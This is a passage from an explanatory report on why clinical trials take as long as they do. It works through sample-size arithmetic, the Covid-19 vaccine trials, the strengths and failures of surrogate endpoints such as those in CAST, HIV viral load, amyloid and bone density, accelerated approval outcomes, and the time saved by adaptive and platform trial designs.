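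The main trial of lecanemab, an antibody that removes the protein amyloid from the brain, treated 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease for 18 months. On an 18-point scale, the placebo group worsened by 1.66 points and the lecanemab group by 1.21, a difference of 0.45. If the gap between the groups grew steadily, it would have been about 0.22 points after nine months. A nine-month trial would therefore have needed about 7,200 people to provide equally strong evidence, a six-month trial about 16,000 and a three-month trial about 65,000.

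These numbers assume that scores vary as much between people after three months as after eighteen. In practice, the variation grows with time, so a short trial is somewhat less noisy and the penalty for shortening it is smaller. But if a drug needs months to clear amyloid before it can slow the disease, the penalty is larger, because the early difference between the groups is even smaller than it would be if they diverged steadily.

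Shortening treatment can also make the whole trial longer. Recruiting the 1,795 people took about two years, or 75 a month, so the trial lasted about 42 months from the first dose to the final visit. At that pace, recruiting 7,200 people for a trial with nine months of treatment would have taken eight years. The quickest design would have been smaller, treating about 930 people for 25 months and taking 37 months including recruitment.

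With recruitment ten times faster, the quickest design would treat about 4,000 people for a year and finish in a little over 17 months, which is only about twice as fast. Under these assumptions, the shortest possible duration is inversely proportional to the cube root of the recruitment rate, so making the trial ten times faster would take a thousand times the recruitment.

Prevention trials take even longer, because healthy people decline more slowly. The A4 trial tested another amyloid antibody, solanezumab, in 1,169 older people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms, and followed each for about 4.5 years. If such people decline a third as fast as the patients in the lecanemab trial, a drug that slowed decline by the same percentage would need 4.5 years instead of 18 months to produce the same difference. Detecting the smaller difference at 18 months would take nine times as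 many people. Solanezumab didn't slow decline at all, so a larger A4 would only have confirmed the failure. Measuring amyloid itself would be much quicker, but it could replace measuring decline only if amyloid is a valid surrogate endpoint.

### How did the Covid-19 vaccine trials finish in four months?

The first Covid-19 vaccine trials had the advantages of a common disease, a strong effect and tens of thousands of volunteers. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial on July 27, 2020, and enrolled about 43,500 people. On November 18 they announced the final count of 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Moderna started on the same day with about 30,400 people and announced 196 cases on November 30, 185 of them in the placebo group.

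Pfizer had planned for 164 cases and Moderna for 151. For a vaccine that prevents 60 percent of cases, Schoenfeld's formula gives about 50 if the trial only has to show that the vaccine has some effect. The companies had to show that their vaccines prevented more than 30 percent of cases, which raises the number to about 134, before any allowance for early looks at the data.

The cases came in quickly because the epidemic was growing. Pfizer's count rose from 94 to 170 between its announcements on November 9 and 18. But the application also had to wait for safety data, because the FDA wanted at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half of the participants. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, so about twelve of the trial's sixteen weeks had to pass after half of the participants had joined. Doubling the number of volunteers would have produced the cases sooner but would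 not have brought the application forward by much. Two months of follow-up was enough to look for common side effects but not for very rare or late ones.

Most of the time saved on these vaccines came from outside the trials. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports that Covid-19 products took a median of 1.3 years from first human trial to European approval, compared with 7.3 years for all infectious-disease products. Companies overlapped the phases, governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. According to the same analysis, such an effort can't be routine because it overburdened the staff who ran and reviewed the trials.

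### Are trials slow because drugs are weak?

Dario Amodei has argued that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, and that AI could speed them up by designing better drugs. The formula supports the first claim. The number of events required is inversely proportional to the square of ln HR, so a trial of a moderately stronger drug needs far fewer events.

| Reduction in risk | Hazard ratio | Events needed | Wait with 5,000 people |
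|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 3,787 | 28 years |
| 25% | 0.75 | 508 | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 0.50 | 88 | 4 months |
| 75% | 0.25 | 22 | 5 weeks |

The waits again assume that 5 percent of participants, averaged over both groups, have an event each year. A strong drug prevents many of the events researchers are waiting to count, so if 5 percent is the placebo group's rate instead, the wait at a hazard ratio of 0.5 is closer to six months than to four.

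The saving in a real trial would be smaller, because recruiting patients still takes time. If the drug in Chen's simulated cancer trial halved the death rate, the trial would need 88 deaths instead of about 510. At the same recruitment pace, it would reach that number in about 16 months instead of 48. Cutting the required deaths almost sixfold would make the trial about three times faster.

The same applies to Alzheimer's disease. A drug that stopped decline completely would produce a difference almost four times as large as lecanemab's. Researchers could detect that difference in about five months with as many people as the lecanemab trial enrolled, or with only about 130 people if they kept its 18-month length. So these trials are long partly because the drugs are weak and partly because the disease progresses slowly.

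But a stronger drug doesn't necessarily have a shorter lag, and the lag matters more in a shorter trial. If the drug in Chen's trial took three months to act, about a fifth of the deaths in the original 48-month version would occur within three months of the patient joining, compared with about half in the 16-month version. The researchers would then have to extend the shorter trial or recruit more people. A short trial also can't show whether the benefit lasts. With five months of data on an Alzheimer's drug, doctors wouldn't know whether it still helped in the third year.

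Detecting rare side effects takes just as many patients however well the drug works, and a trial of only 130 people would miss most of them. A stronger effect may shorten screening trials the least. Even if a test found every cancer early and treatment cured them all, a trial would take years to show a large reduction in deaths, because most of the people saved would have lived several more years without screening.

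## How much time do surrogate endpoints save, and how often do they mislead?

Surrogate endpoints shorten cancer trials by a few months to a year and a half, and should shorten osteoporosis trials by one to three years. How often they mislead depends on the disease. Viral load has worked very well for HIV drugs. Between 2013 and 2017, the FDA approved some cancer drugs early based on surrogates, and companies later showed longer survival or better quality of life in fewer than half of those cases.

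Surrogates reduce accumulation time because researchers can measure a surrogate such as bone density in every participant. A surrogate also tends to change before the outcome does, which reduces lag. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol within weeks. Saving this time doesn't help if a treatment improves the surrogate without improving patients' health.

### The heart-rhythm drugs that raised the death rate

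Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have them often are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these beats very effectively. By the late 1980s many American doctors prescribed such drugs to survivors, assuming that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this assumption in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Researchers first gave the drugs to every patient. They then randomly assigned only the patients whose extra beats had fallen by at least 80 percent to the drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone in the main comparison.

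After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which in damaged heart muscle can probably set off the fatal rhythms that doctors were trying to prevent. Researchers tested a third drug, moricizine, for longer, but stopped in 1991 after 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 in the control group.

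The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial less than two years after enrollment began. A trial that counted deaths would have been quick enough from the start, but doctors had used the drugs for years before anyone ran one.

### What makes a surrogate valid?

Extra heartbeats predicted death well but were a poor surrogate for it. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* gives two requirements for a valid surrogate. It has to correlate strongly with the outcome that matters to patients, and a treatment's effect on it has to capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. Extra heartbeats failed the second requirement in CAST because the drugs also affected the heart in ways that a count of extra beats didn't reflect.

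In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice turned this idea into a formal test, which researchers usually break down into four criteria. The first three are that the treatment changes the surrogate, that it changes the clinical outcome, and that the surrogate predicts the outcome. The fourth, which is the hardest to meet, is that once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help you predict their outcome. Under this criterion, a patient on flecainide and an untreated patient with equally few extra beats would have to have the same risk of dying.

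It's hard to show that a surrogate meets the fourth criterion. Researchers would need to prove that no difference remains between the treatments, but in a trial they can only fail to find one. Even with convincing evidence for one drug, they wouldn't know whether the next drug will behave the same way.

Statisticians therefore prefer to compare many trials. They plot each trial as a point, with the drug's effect on the surrogate along one axis and its effect on the clinical outcome along the other. The *trial-level R²* measures how closely the points follow a line. It ranges from 0, where the effect on the surrogate doesn't predict the clinical effect at all, to 1, where it predicts it perfectly. Researchers often treat 0.65 as the threshold for a strong surrogate, though regulators don't apply it as a fixed rule. IFP's *Proxy Praxis* points out that the figure is only 0.58 for diastolic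 blood pressure, which researchers have long accepted as a surrogate for stroke.

A surrogate can correlate much more strongly with survival among patients than across trials. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer partly because they were healthier to begin with, even if the drug does nothing for survival. Comparing randomised groups removes this problem.

But each point on the plot is a finished trial in which researchers measured both the surrogate and the outcome. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in digestive oncology trials* also says that evaluating a surrogate takes data from completed phase 3 trials. Researchers have to run the slow trials at least once, so a surrogate mostly saves time for later drugs. It may not save time for a drug with a new mechanism, which could affect patients in ways that the earlier drugs did not. The same requirement is an obstacle for aging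 clocks, since researchers have no finished human lifespan trials to compare them with.

### Surrogates that have held up

Drugs can lower the amount of HIV in the blood within weeks, while an untreated infection usually takes years to develop into AIDS. Researchers first tried a different surrogate, the number of CD4 immune cells, but it was less reliable. In the Concorde trial, people who started the drug zidovudine early kept higher CD4 counts but didn't live longer. Viral load predicted illness and death better across trials, and by the late 1990s the FDA accepted 24 weeks of viral load data for early approval and 48 weeks for regular approval. As the new drug combinations spread, the US death rate from HIV fell by 47 percent between 1996 and 1997. A workshop at the National Academies named HIV drugs among the successes of early approval based on surrogates, along with the leukaemia drug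 imatinib.

Blood pressure is an older example. Ellenberg (1993) observes in *Surrogate endpoints* that lowering it does nothing a patient would notice at the time. But large trials had shown that lowering it prevents strokes and heart attacks, so makers of new blood pressure drugs only had to show that their drugs lowered blood pressure.

LDL cholesterol has similar support as a surrogate. Across the statin trials, each reduction of one millimole per litre cut heart attacks, strokes and related events by about a fifth, and drugs that lower LDL in other ways have fitted the pattern reasonably well. The FDA approved evolocumab, an injected LDL drug, in August 2015. The 27,564-person trial that showed it prevented cardiovascular events reported results in March 2017, so the surrogate brought approval forward by at least a year and a half.

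A drug can improve even a good surrogate and still do harm by another route. Pfizer's torcetrapib lowered LDL by 25 percent and raised HDL, often called good cholesterol, by 72 percent. Pfizer stopped the drug's main trial in December 2006 because 93 people taking it had died, compared with 59 in the control group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, which may explain some of the deaths. HDL also turned out to be a poor surrogate, since other drugs that raised it mostly failed to prevent heart attacks.

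The newest of these surrogates is *minimal residual disease* in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Sensitive tests can find one cancer cell among 100,000 marrow cells. Patients with newly diagnosed myeloma can now go years before the disease returns, while the test can give a result after about a year of treatment. In April 2024 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 12 to 0 in favour of using minimal residual disease for early approval. Its correlation with outcomes was strong among patients but weaker across trials, so it makes sense that companies would still have to confirm the benefit later.

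### How many months do surrogates save in cancer trials?

Cancer researchers mostly use two surrogates. The *response rate* is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, and *progression-free survival* is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. *Value of Adaptive Trials and Surrogate Endpoints for Clinical Decision-Making* cites a study of metastatic breast cancer in which the median time to progression was 7.1 months and the median survival was 21.6 months. A trial that measures progression might therefore finish more than a year sooner.

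The measured saving is smaller. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*, measured the time from the first patient's enrollment to the analysis in the trials behind 188 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2017. They adjusted for how fast each trial recruited and how many earlier treatments its patients had received.

| Endpoint | Median length | Saving compared with survival | Saving after adjustment |
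|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 33 months | – | – |
| Progression | 31 months | 2 months | 11 months |
| Response | 25 months | 8 months | 19 months |

The adjusted figures estimate how much time a company would save if it changed the endpoint but recruited at the same pace. In practice, trials that measured response recruited much more slowly than survival trials, at a median of 9 patients a month compared with 32, and were much smaller, with 136 patients compared with 676. At 9 patients a month, recruiting 136 people takes about 15 months, more than half of the 25 months. Some companies seem to have used the surrogate more to save money than to save time.

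Some of the remaining time goes to checking that an improvement in the surrogate lasts. The FDA often wants to know how long tumours stay smaller, so researchers must keep following patients after the first response.

For patients who had already received at least two treatments, the saving disappeared. Trials that measured response took a median of 26 months and those that measured survival took 23, although there were only three survival trials. These patients tend to die sooner, so survival doesn't take long to measure. Yet companies used response most often in this group, in 19 of 24 approvals, compared with 17 of 71 for patients receiving their first treatment.

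Chen and colleagues conclude that waiting for survival instead of progression would lengthen the development of a cancer drug by about 12 percent. That delay would harm patients if the drug works, but it is much shorter than the difference between progression and survival times suggests, because researchers have to spend time enrolling patients whichever endpoint they use.

### What does accelerated approval save?

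Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must run a confirmatory trial afterwards, and the FDA can then convert the approval to a regular one or have the drug withdrawn for that use.

Estimates of the time saved range from nothing to three years. Brown and colleagues associate accelerated approval with 3.0 fewer years of development (uncertainty range 1.5 to 4.5), after adjusting for the FDA's other programmes. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) reports a median of 4.9 years from the application to start human trials to the application for approval, compared with 7.2 years for drugs in no expedited programme.

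Demirci and colleagues found that accelerated approval saved no time for orphan drugs. The median time was 7.2 years both for the 19 drugs with accelerated approval and for the 28 without it. *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries* reports a similar result for 51 cancer drugs from 1995 to 2008, which took 7.3 years with accelerated approval and 7.2 without. In *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology*, the difference was about six months and could easily have been due to chance.

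The choice of comparison explains part of this range, but not all of it. Drugs with accelerated approval often also have *breakthrough* status, which the FDA gives to drugs with unusually strong early results, and such drugs tend to move quickly whatever the endpoint. Wong and colleagues compared accelerated-approval drugs with drugs that had no special status. The two groups in Demirci's study were more alike, because both had priority review and either breakthrough or fast-track status. But Brown and colleagues also adjusted for breakthrough status and still found a three-year difference.

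Surrogate endpoints may save less time in rare diseases, because a quicker measurement at the end makes little difference when a company spends years looking for patients. Demirci's database may also miss a drug's first human trial or include trials for unrelated diseases. With only 19 drugs in one group, the study could have missed a saving of about a year. An earlier study that Demirci led did find faster development for cancer drugs with accelerated approval.

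These figures exclude the confirmatory trial. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that conversion from accelerated to regular approval took a median of 3.1 years. Adding Wong's 4.9 years and about eight months of review gives 8.7 years from the first human trial to regular approval, compared with 8.3 years for Wong's drugs with no expedited programme. The two studies cover different drugs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that patients get drugs sooner under accelerated approval while doctors don't learn any sooner whether the drugs help.

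### How many accelerated approvals turn out to help patients?

OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* reports on a 2024 *JAMA* study by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff that followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, granted from 2013 to 2017, for more than five years. The study counted each use of a drug separately. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the 46 (43 percent). Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) adds that 19 showed no such improvement and 7 had no results yet.

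According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), 10 of the 46 drugs given accelerated approval (22 percent) left the market, and 7 (15 percent) still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years. The FDA converted the other 29 to regular approval. Only 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, so the FDA must have converted at least 9 without evidence of either. It could do so because many confirmatory trials also measure surrogates.

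Between 2013 and 2017, the time it took to withdraw a drug without a proven benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time it took to convert a drug from accelerated to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

In a newer and larger count, Tibau and colleagues covered 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 30, and 34 were still waiting. Among the 102 conversions, 34 confirmatory trials showed longer survival. That number may understate the survival benefit, because patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. On a European scale that also takes side effects and quality of life into account, 46 of the 98 trials that could be scored showed a high benefit.

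Companies could shorten the wait for confirmation, without any new science, by starting confirmatory trials earlier. Conversion to full approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to require that the trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

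The delay does the most damage when doctors prescribe a drug so widely that researchers can't find volunteers for a placebo group. The FDA gave Makena, a hormone injection, accelerated approval in 2011 because it had reduced births before 37 weeks, the surrogate endpoint, in a trial of 463 women. The confirmatory trial ran for about nine years and recruited mostly outside the US, largely in Russia and Ukraine. Among its 1,708 women, Makena neither prevented early births nor made babies healthier, and the FDA withdrew approval in 2023. The surrogate didn't really mislead here, because the confirmatory trial found no effect on it either.

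Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what about 179,000 people on Medicare gained from early access to drugs under 90 accelerated approvals. About 45 percent received a drug that lengthened survival, and 17 percent received one whose approval for that use was later withdrawn. Early access added about 76,000 years of life, or an average of five months per person. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

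Counting failures can also be misleading. Most accelerated approvals did little for survival, but a few drugs worked so well that patients would have lost tens of thousands of years of life if approval had waited for proof. Nobody knows at the time of approval which drugs those are.

### Is amyloid a good surrogate for Alzheimer's disease?

Amyloid plaques build up in the brain years before symptoms of Alzheimer's disease appear, and scans can show within months whether a drug removes them. Detecting a difference in memory takes much longer, as the lecanemab and A4 trials showed.

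The FDA first accepted a reduction in amyloid as a basis for accelerated approval in June 2021, for Biogen's drug aducanumab. Biogen had stopped two identical trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. It later analysed the complete data and found that the higher dose had slowed decline by 22 percent in one trial and not at all in the other, although it had removed amyloid in both. None of the FDA's outside advisers thought the positive trial was enough to show the drug worked. About a third of patients on the higher dose developed brain swelling, which an amyloid scan doesn't measure. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 before finishing the confirmatory trial.

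Lecanemab provides better evidence for the surrogate. It cleared most of the plaque and slowed decline by 27 percent. Donanemab, another antibody that clears plaque, produced a similar result, while solanezumab, which removes very little, did not slow decline. These results suggest that removing a lot of amyloid helps somewhat. But there are too few trials to estimate a reliable trial-level R², and aducanumab's two trials show that similar amounts of plaque removal can accompany different clinical results.

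The surrogate saved very little time for lecanemab. The FDA granted accelerated approval in January 2023 and regular approval six months later, because the large trial had already finished.

### Twelve years to qualify bone density

Researchers understood bone density well as a surrogate in osteoporosis, but it still took them twelve years to get it accepted. Doctors have measured it routinely since the 1980s, but since the mid-1990s, after fluoride failed, companies have had to count fractures. According to IFP, these trials of 10,000 to 16,000 people often last three to five years or more and cost over $500 million.

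A group of academics began the SABRE project in 2013 to show that bone density could replace fractures as an endpoint in trials. They didn't need to run new trials, but they did need the individual records of more than 150,000 people from 50 old ones. Many companies and research groups held these records, and some of the datasets had changed owners in mergers. Finding the data, agreeing terms and analysing it took until 2018, and the FDA process took another seven years. SABRE spent about $2 million, mostly from drug companies, and one of its leaders told IFP that more staff would have made it faster.

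Almost all of these twelve years were administrative time. The irreducible part, following tens of thousands of women to see who broke a bone, had already happened in the earlier trials.

Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, used SABRE's data to study how long a trial has to wait before measuring bone density. They calculated the trial-level R² for scans at three time points, using 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants.

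| Type of fracture | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine, seen on X-ray | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| All fractures diagnosed from symptoms | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Hip | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Waiting longer makes the surrogate more reliable, though most of the improvement comes by 18 months. Bone density is worst at predicting hip fractures, the most dangerous kind. This may be partly because the 24-month analysis included 837 hip fractures, compared with 4,402 spine fractures, so chance has more influence on each trial's hip result. The range of uncertainty for the hip estimate at 24 months is 0.02 to 0.65.

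Vilaca and colleagues also calculated how much a drug has to raise bone density before one can expect it to reduce fractures. At 24 months, it has to beat placebo by 1.43 percent for the spine and 3.07 percent for the hip. If a new drug raised density by 2.5 percent more than placebo, the past trials would support a claim about spine fractures but not one about hip fractures.

A surrogate that works for one type of drug can fail for another, as bone density did for fluoride. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density*, therefore checked whether density gains predict fewer fractures for drugs that build new bone as well as for those that slow its breakdown. They mostly did, although three of the bone-building drugs reduced spine fractures by more than their density gains predicted, in small trials. Odanacatib also fit the relationship,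 but its density gains did not predict the strokes.

Since the FDA qualified the 24-month bone density measurement in December 2025, any company can use it in phase 3 trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis without renegotiating the endpoint. IFP had expected density trials to take less than 18 months, but with a 24-month scan they'll take more than two years, including recruitment. That still saves about one to three years. A trial started after the FDA's decision couldn't have its last scan until 2028, so nobody yet knows how much time the surrogate saves in practice.

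In July 2025, the FDA allowed Entera Bio to use bone density as an endpoint in its phase 3 trial of a bone-building tablet, five months before the endpoint was officially qualified. Negotiating privately was faster for Entera, but it doesn't establish the endpoint for other companies.

### Surrogates and research money

Only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development, which Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* attributes to the size and cost of fracture trials. It reports that 84 percent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 percent across all diseases, so a high failure rate doesn't explain the shortage. Researchers can produce similar bone loss in rats by removing their ovaries, and results in these rats predict well which drugs will work in people.

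A 2015 study by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams compared blood cancers with solid tumours. According to IFP's summary, the FDA relied on surrogates for 92 percent of blood cancer approvals and 53 percent of solid tumour approvals, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money. A company's patents keep running during a trial, so a shorter trial leaves more years to sell the drug without competition.

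The two groups of cancers differ in other ways. Blood is much easier to sample than a lung tumour, and some of the extra money may have been invested because the scientific prospects were better. The economists estimated separately that getting a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. By that estimate, the 11 months a company saves by measuring progression instead of survival would raise investment by roughly 6 to 21 percent. Some of that money would pay for drugs that improve only the surrogate.

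## How much time do adaptive, platform and Bayesian trials save?

Adaptive, platform and Bayesian designs can shorten a single trial by several months, and a series of trials by about a year. Most of the published savings come from simulations, project plans or the designers' own estimates, because researchers rarely run a conventional trial of the same drug for comparison. The designs reduce accumulation time and administrative time, but they can't make a drug act sooner.

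In an *adaptive trial*, researchers use early participants' results to change the rest of the trial, following rules they set before it began.

### How much time does early stopping save?

The simplest adaptation is an *interim look*, in which an independent committee examines the results before the planned end and recommends stopping if the answer is already clear. A trial with several planned looks is called *group-sequential*.

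Repeated looks at the data raise the risk of a false positive. If researchers analyze a trial of a useless drug three times as results accumulate, each time accepting the usual 5 percent risk, they have about an 11 percent chance of finding a difference that isn't there. Statisticians therefore demand stronger evidence at the early looks. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common choice, a trial with three evenly spaced looks stops early for benefit only if the p-value is below 0.0005 at the first or 0.014 at the second. The final threshold is 0.045, slightly stricter than the usual 0.05.

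The 5,000-person trial described earlier takes 25 months to reach the 508 events needed to detect a hazard ratio of 0.75. With three looks at the data, researchers need up to 516 events to keep the same power. In this example, they also stop for *futility*, ending the trial if the treated group is doing no better than the control group at either of the first two looks.

| Look | Events | Month | Chance of stopping here if the drug works | Chance of stopping here if it does nothing |
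|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 172 | 8 | 9% | 50% |
| Second | 344 | 17 | 53% | 13% |
| Final | 516 | 25 | 38% | 37% |
| Expected length | | | 19 months | 16 months |

The interim looks save an average of six months if the drug works and nine if it doesn't. But they also create about a 3 percent chance that researchers will abandon a working drug after an unlucky start. Merck's odanacatib trial stopped at about the same point as the second look, after two-thirds of the hip fractures required by its design.

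Trials that stop early tend to overestimate the benefit. This trial could stop for benefit at the first look only if it measured a hazard ratio of 0.59 or lower. A drug that really cuts the risk by 25 percent would therefore have to appear, by luck, to cut it by at least 41 percent. At the second look the threshold is about 0.77, so the overestimate is much smaller, but stopping there still leaves a third less follow-up for detecting side effects.

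*Adaptive designs were primarily used but inadequately reported* gives some evidence of how often real adaptive trials end up smaller. Of the 108 early-phase trials it covers, 47 percent enrolled fewer patients than expected and 23 percent enrolled more. These figures compare each trial's enrollment with its own plan, so they don't show how many patients or months an adaptive design saves over a conventional one. Some of the smaller trials may also have struggled to recruit.

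Interim looks save little if patients join faster than their results arrive. *A model-based approach for simulating adaptive clinical studies with surrogate endpoints* describes a simulated trial of three active treatments and a control, in which researchers drop two treatments partway through. The trial needed 357 patients on average, compared with 364 for a conventional design. At the interim look, the two dropped groups already included about 40 patients whose results were incomplete. With slower enrollment, the trial would have needed fewer patients but taken longer.

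A lag in the drug's effect makes early looks less useful too, as it did in Chen's simulated immunotherapy trial.

### Can one trial do the work of two?

A *seamless* trial combines two phases under one plan, so researchers can move from choosing a dose to testing it without closing one trial and setting up another. This mainly saves administrative time.

Eli Lilly used such a design for AWARD-5, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide that enrolled patients between 2008 and 2011. The trial started with seven doses. An algorithm analyzed the results every two weeks and chose two doses at the earliest date the plan allowed, before anyone had reached the main 12-month visit. Enrollment continued without a pause.

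Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, estimates that the seamless switch saved at least a year compared with running a phase 2 trial and then setting up a separate phase 3. Berry helped design the trial, and nobody ran the slower version for comparison. The estimate is still plausible, because the average gap between the two phases in the Tufts analysis was longer than a year. Choosing doses based on early measurements saved some of the time, but it would have been a serious mistake if those measurements had led to the wrong doses.

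*Seamless phase IIa/IIb adaptive design with the same primary endpoint* gives a more detailed breakdown for a planned trial that combines phases 2a and 2b. The seamless version would take about 32 months, compared with about 42 for separate studies. Recruitment would fall from 27 months to 20 and the gap between the studies from 6 months to 1.5, while follow-up would get slightly longer. These figures are planning assumptions. If the company could prepare the second study during the first, the separate studies would take less than 42 months.

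### Does sending more patients to the better treatment help?

*Response-adaptive randomisation* changes the chance of receiving each treatment as results come in, so that later participants are more likely to get whichever is doing best. Its main benefit is better treatment for the people in the trial.

Berry illustrates this with two treatments whose success rates are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If doctors ignore the results as they arrive, half of the patients do well on average. With the best possible adaptive strategy, the expected share rises to 56 percent among four patients and 65 percent among 100. Doctors who knew the better treatment from the start could reach at most 67 percent on average. The calculation assumes that each patient's result is known before the next patient arrives, which is rarely true of a slow disease.

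Response-adaptive randomisation can make a two-group trial slower, because comparisons are most precise when the groups are about the same size. A trial that assigns three-quarters of patients to one treatment needs about a third more people than an evenly split trial for the same power. The method is more useful in a trial like AWARD-5, where researchers can direct patients away from the least promising of several doses.

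### What does a shared control group save?

A *platform trial* is a standing trial in which several treatments share a control group and can enter or leave over time. If four drugs each need 60 treated patients and 60 controls, four separate trials need 480 people, while a platform trial with one shared control group needs 300. Needing fewer people reduces accumulation time when patients are scarce. A drug that joins later can also use hospitals that are already open, which reduces administrative time.

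Hardy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the efficiency of platform trials relative to stand-alone trials*, simulated trials of four antibiotics against resistant infections. Four separate trials starting six months apart took 32 months in total, while a platform that added a drug every six months took 22. The fourth drug entered at month 18 in both designs. It then needed another 14 months in a separate trial, mostly because that trial had to set up its own hospital sites, but only about four on the platform. A stricter standard of proof required more patients, which raised the totals to 36 months for the separate trials and 27 for the platform.

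Hardy and colleagues count time from when the first patient enrolls, so they leave out the time needed to set up the platform. Park, Sharif and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Evaluation of Cost and Time Required for a Platform Trial*, asked 146 experts how long set-up takes, and 16 replied. They estimated 1.31 years for a platform and 0.65 years for a trial with two groups. The extra eight months would offset most of the nine or ten months that Hardy and colleagues found. Adding a drug to an existing platform takes only about three months, so later drugs can start roughly five months sooner than they would in new trials.

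Park and colleagues also report a much larger saving, from a simulation of ten treatments based on STAMPEDE, a British prostate cancer platform that opened in 2005. The simulated platform took 20.75 years, while ten separate trials took roughly 85 years when their lengths were added together. Because the separate trials could run at the same time, that total is a reasonable measure of effort, but not of how long patients would have waited for the answers.

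### Did the cancer and ALS platforms finish sooner?

STAMPEDE allows a rare comparison between a platform and a conventional trial of the same drug. Abiraterone, a hormone treatment, joined the platform in November 2011. Its maker, Janssen, began enrolling men in LATITUDE, a conventional trial with two groups, in February 2013. Both trials reported in June 2017, so LATITUDE took over a year less. A platform's shared control group does not shorten the wait for enough deaths to analyse, and deaths probably accumulated faster in LATITUDE because it enrolled only men with high-risk cancer that had spread, while STAMPEDE also took men at an earlier stage.

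STAMPEDE was designed to stop testing weak drugs early. It planned interim analyses after 114, 215 and 334 control patients had died or had their cancer return. To continue, a treatment needed a hazard ratio below 1.0 at the first analysis, 0.92 at the second and 0.89 at the third. Only treatments that passed all three went on to the final survival analysis, which required 400 deaths in the control group.

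I-SPY 2 tested drugs given before surgery for early breast cancer. Its endpoint was whether any cancer remained at surgery, so results arrived within months. Between 2010 and 2022 it evaluated 23 treatments, about one every six months. Nine did well enough to move to phase 3, and four have since won approval. Berry, who designed the trial, describes it as much faster than standard trials but doesn't give a matched comparison. I-SPY 2 sped up the choice of drugs for phase 3, but each of the nine still needed a phase 3 trial.

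I-SPY 2 is also the best-known example of response-adaptive randomisation. Among patients who received the drug neratinib, 37 percent had no cancer left at surgery, compared with 20 percent of controls. Berry attributes 10 points of the 17-point difference to the algorithm, which assigned neratinib to the types of patient most likely to respond, and 7 to the drug itself. Comparing the two overall percentages therefore overestimates how well neratinib works in an average patient.

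The HEALEY platform tests drugs for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. For each of the first four drugs, about 120 patients received the drug and 40 received a placebo, and the analysis pooled the four placebo groups. Four separate trials with 120 patients in each group would have needed 960 patients instead of 640.

In Mass General Brigham's *Accelerated Drug-Testing Platform for ALS Paves Way for Therapeutic Innovation*, Merit Cudkowicz, who leads the HEALEY trial, says the platform approach halves the time to find an effective treatment. The article gives no calculation. Berry Consultants, which helped design the trial, acknowledges that none of the first seven drugs succeeded on the main analysis, so HEALEY's results can't yet confirm the claim. Ruling out a drug quickly is still useful if the trial runs long enough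 to detect a benefit. *Verdiperstat in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* cautions that 24 weeks of treatment may be too short for drugs that act slowly.

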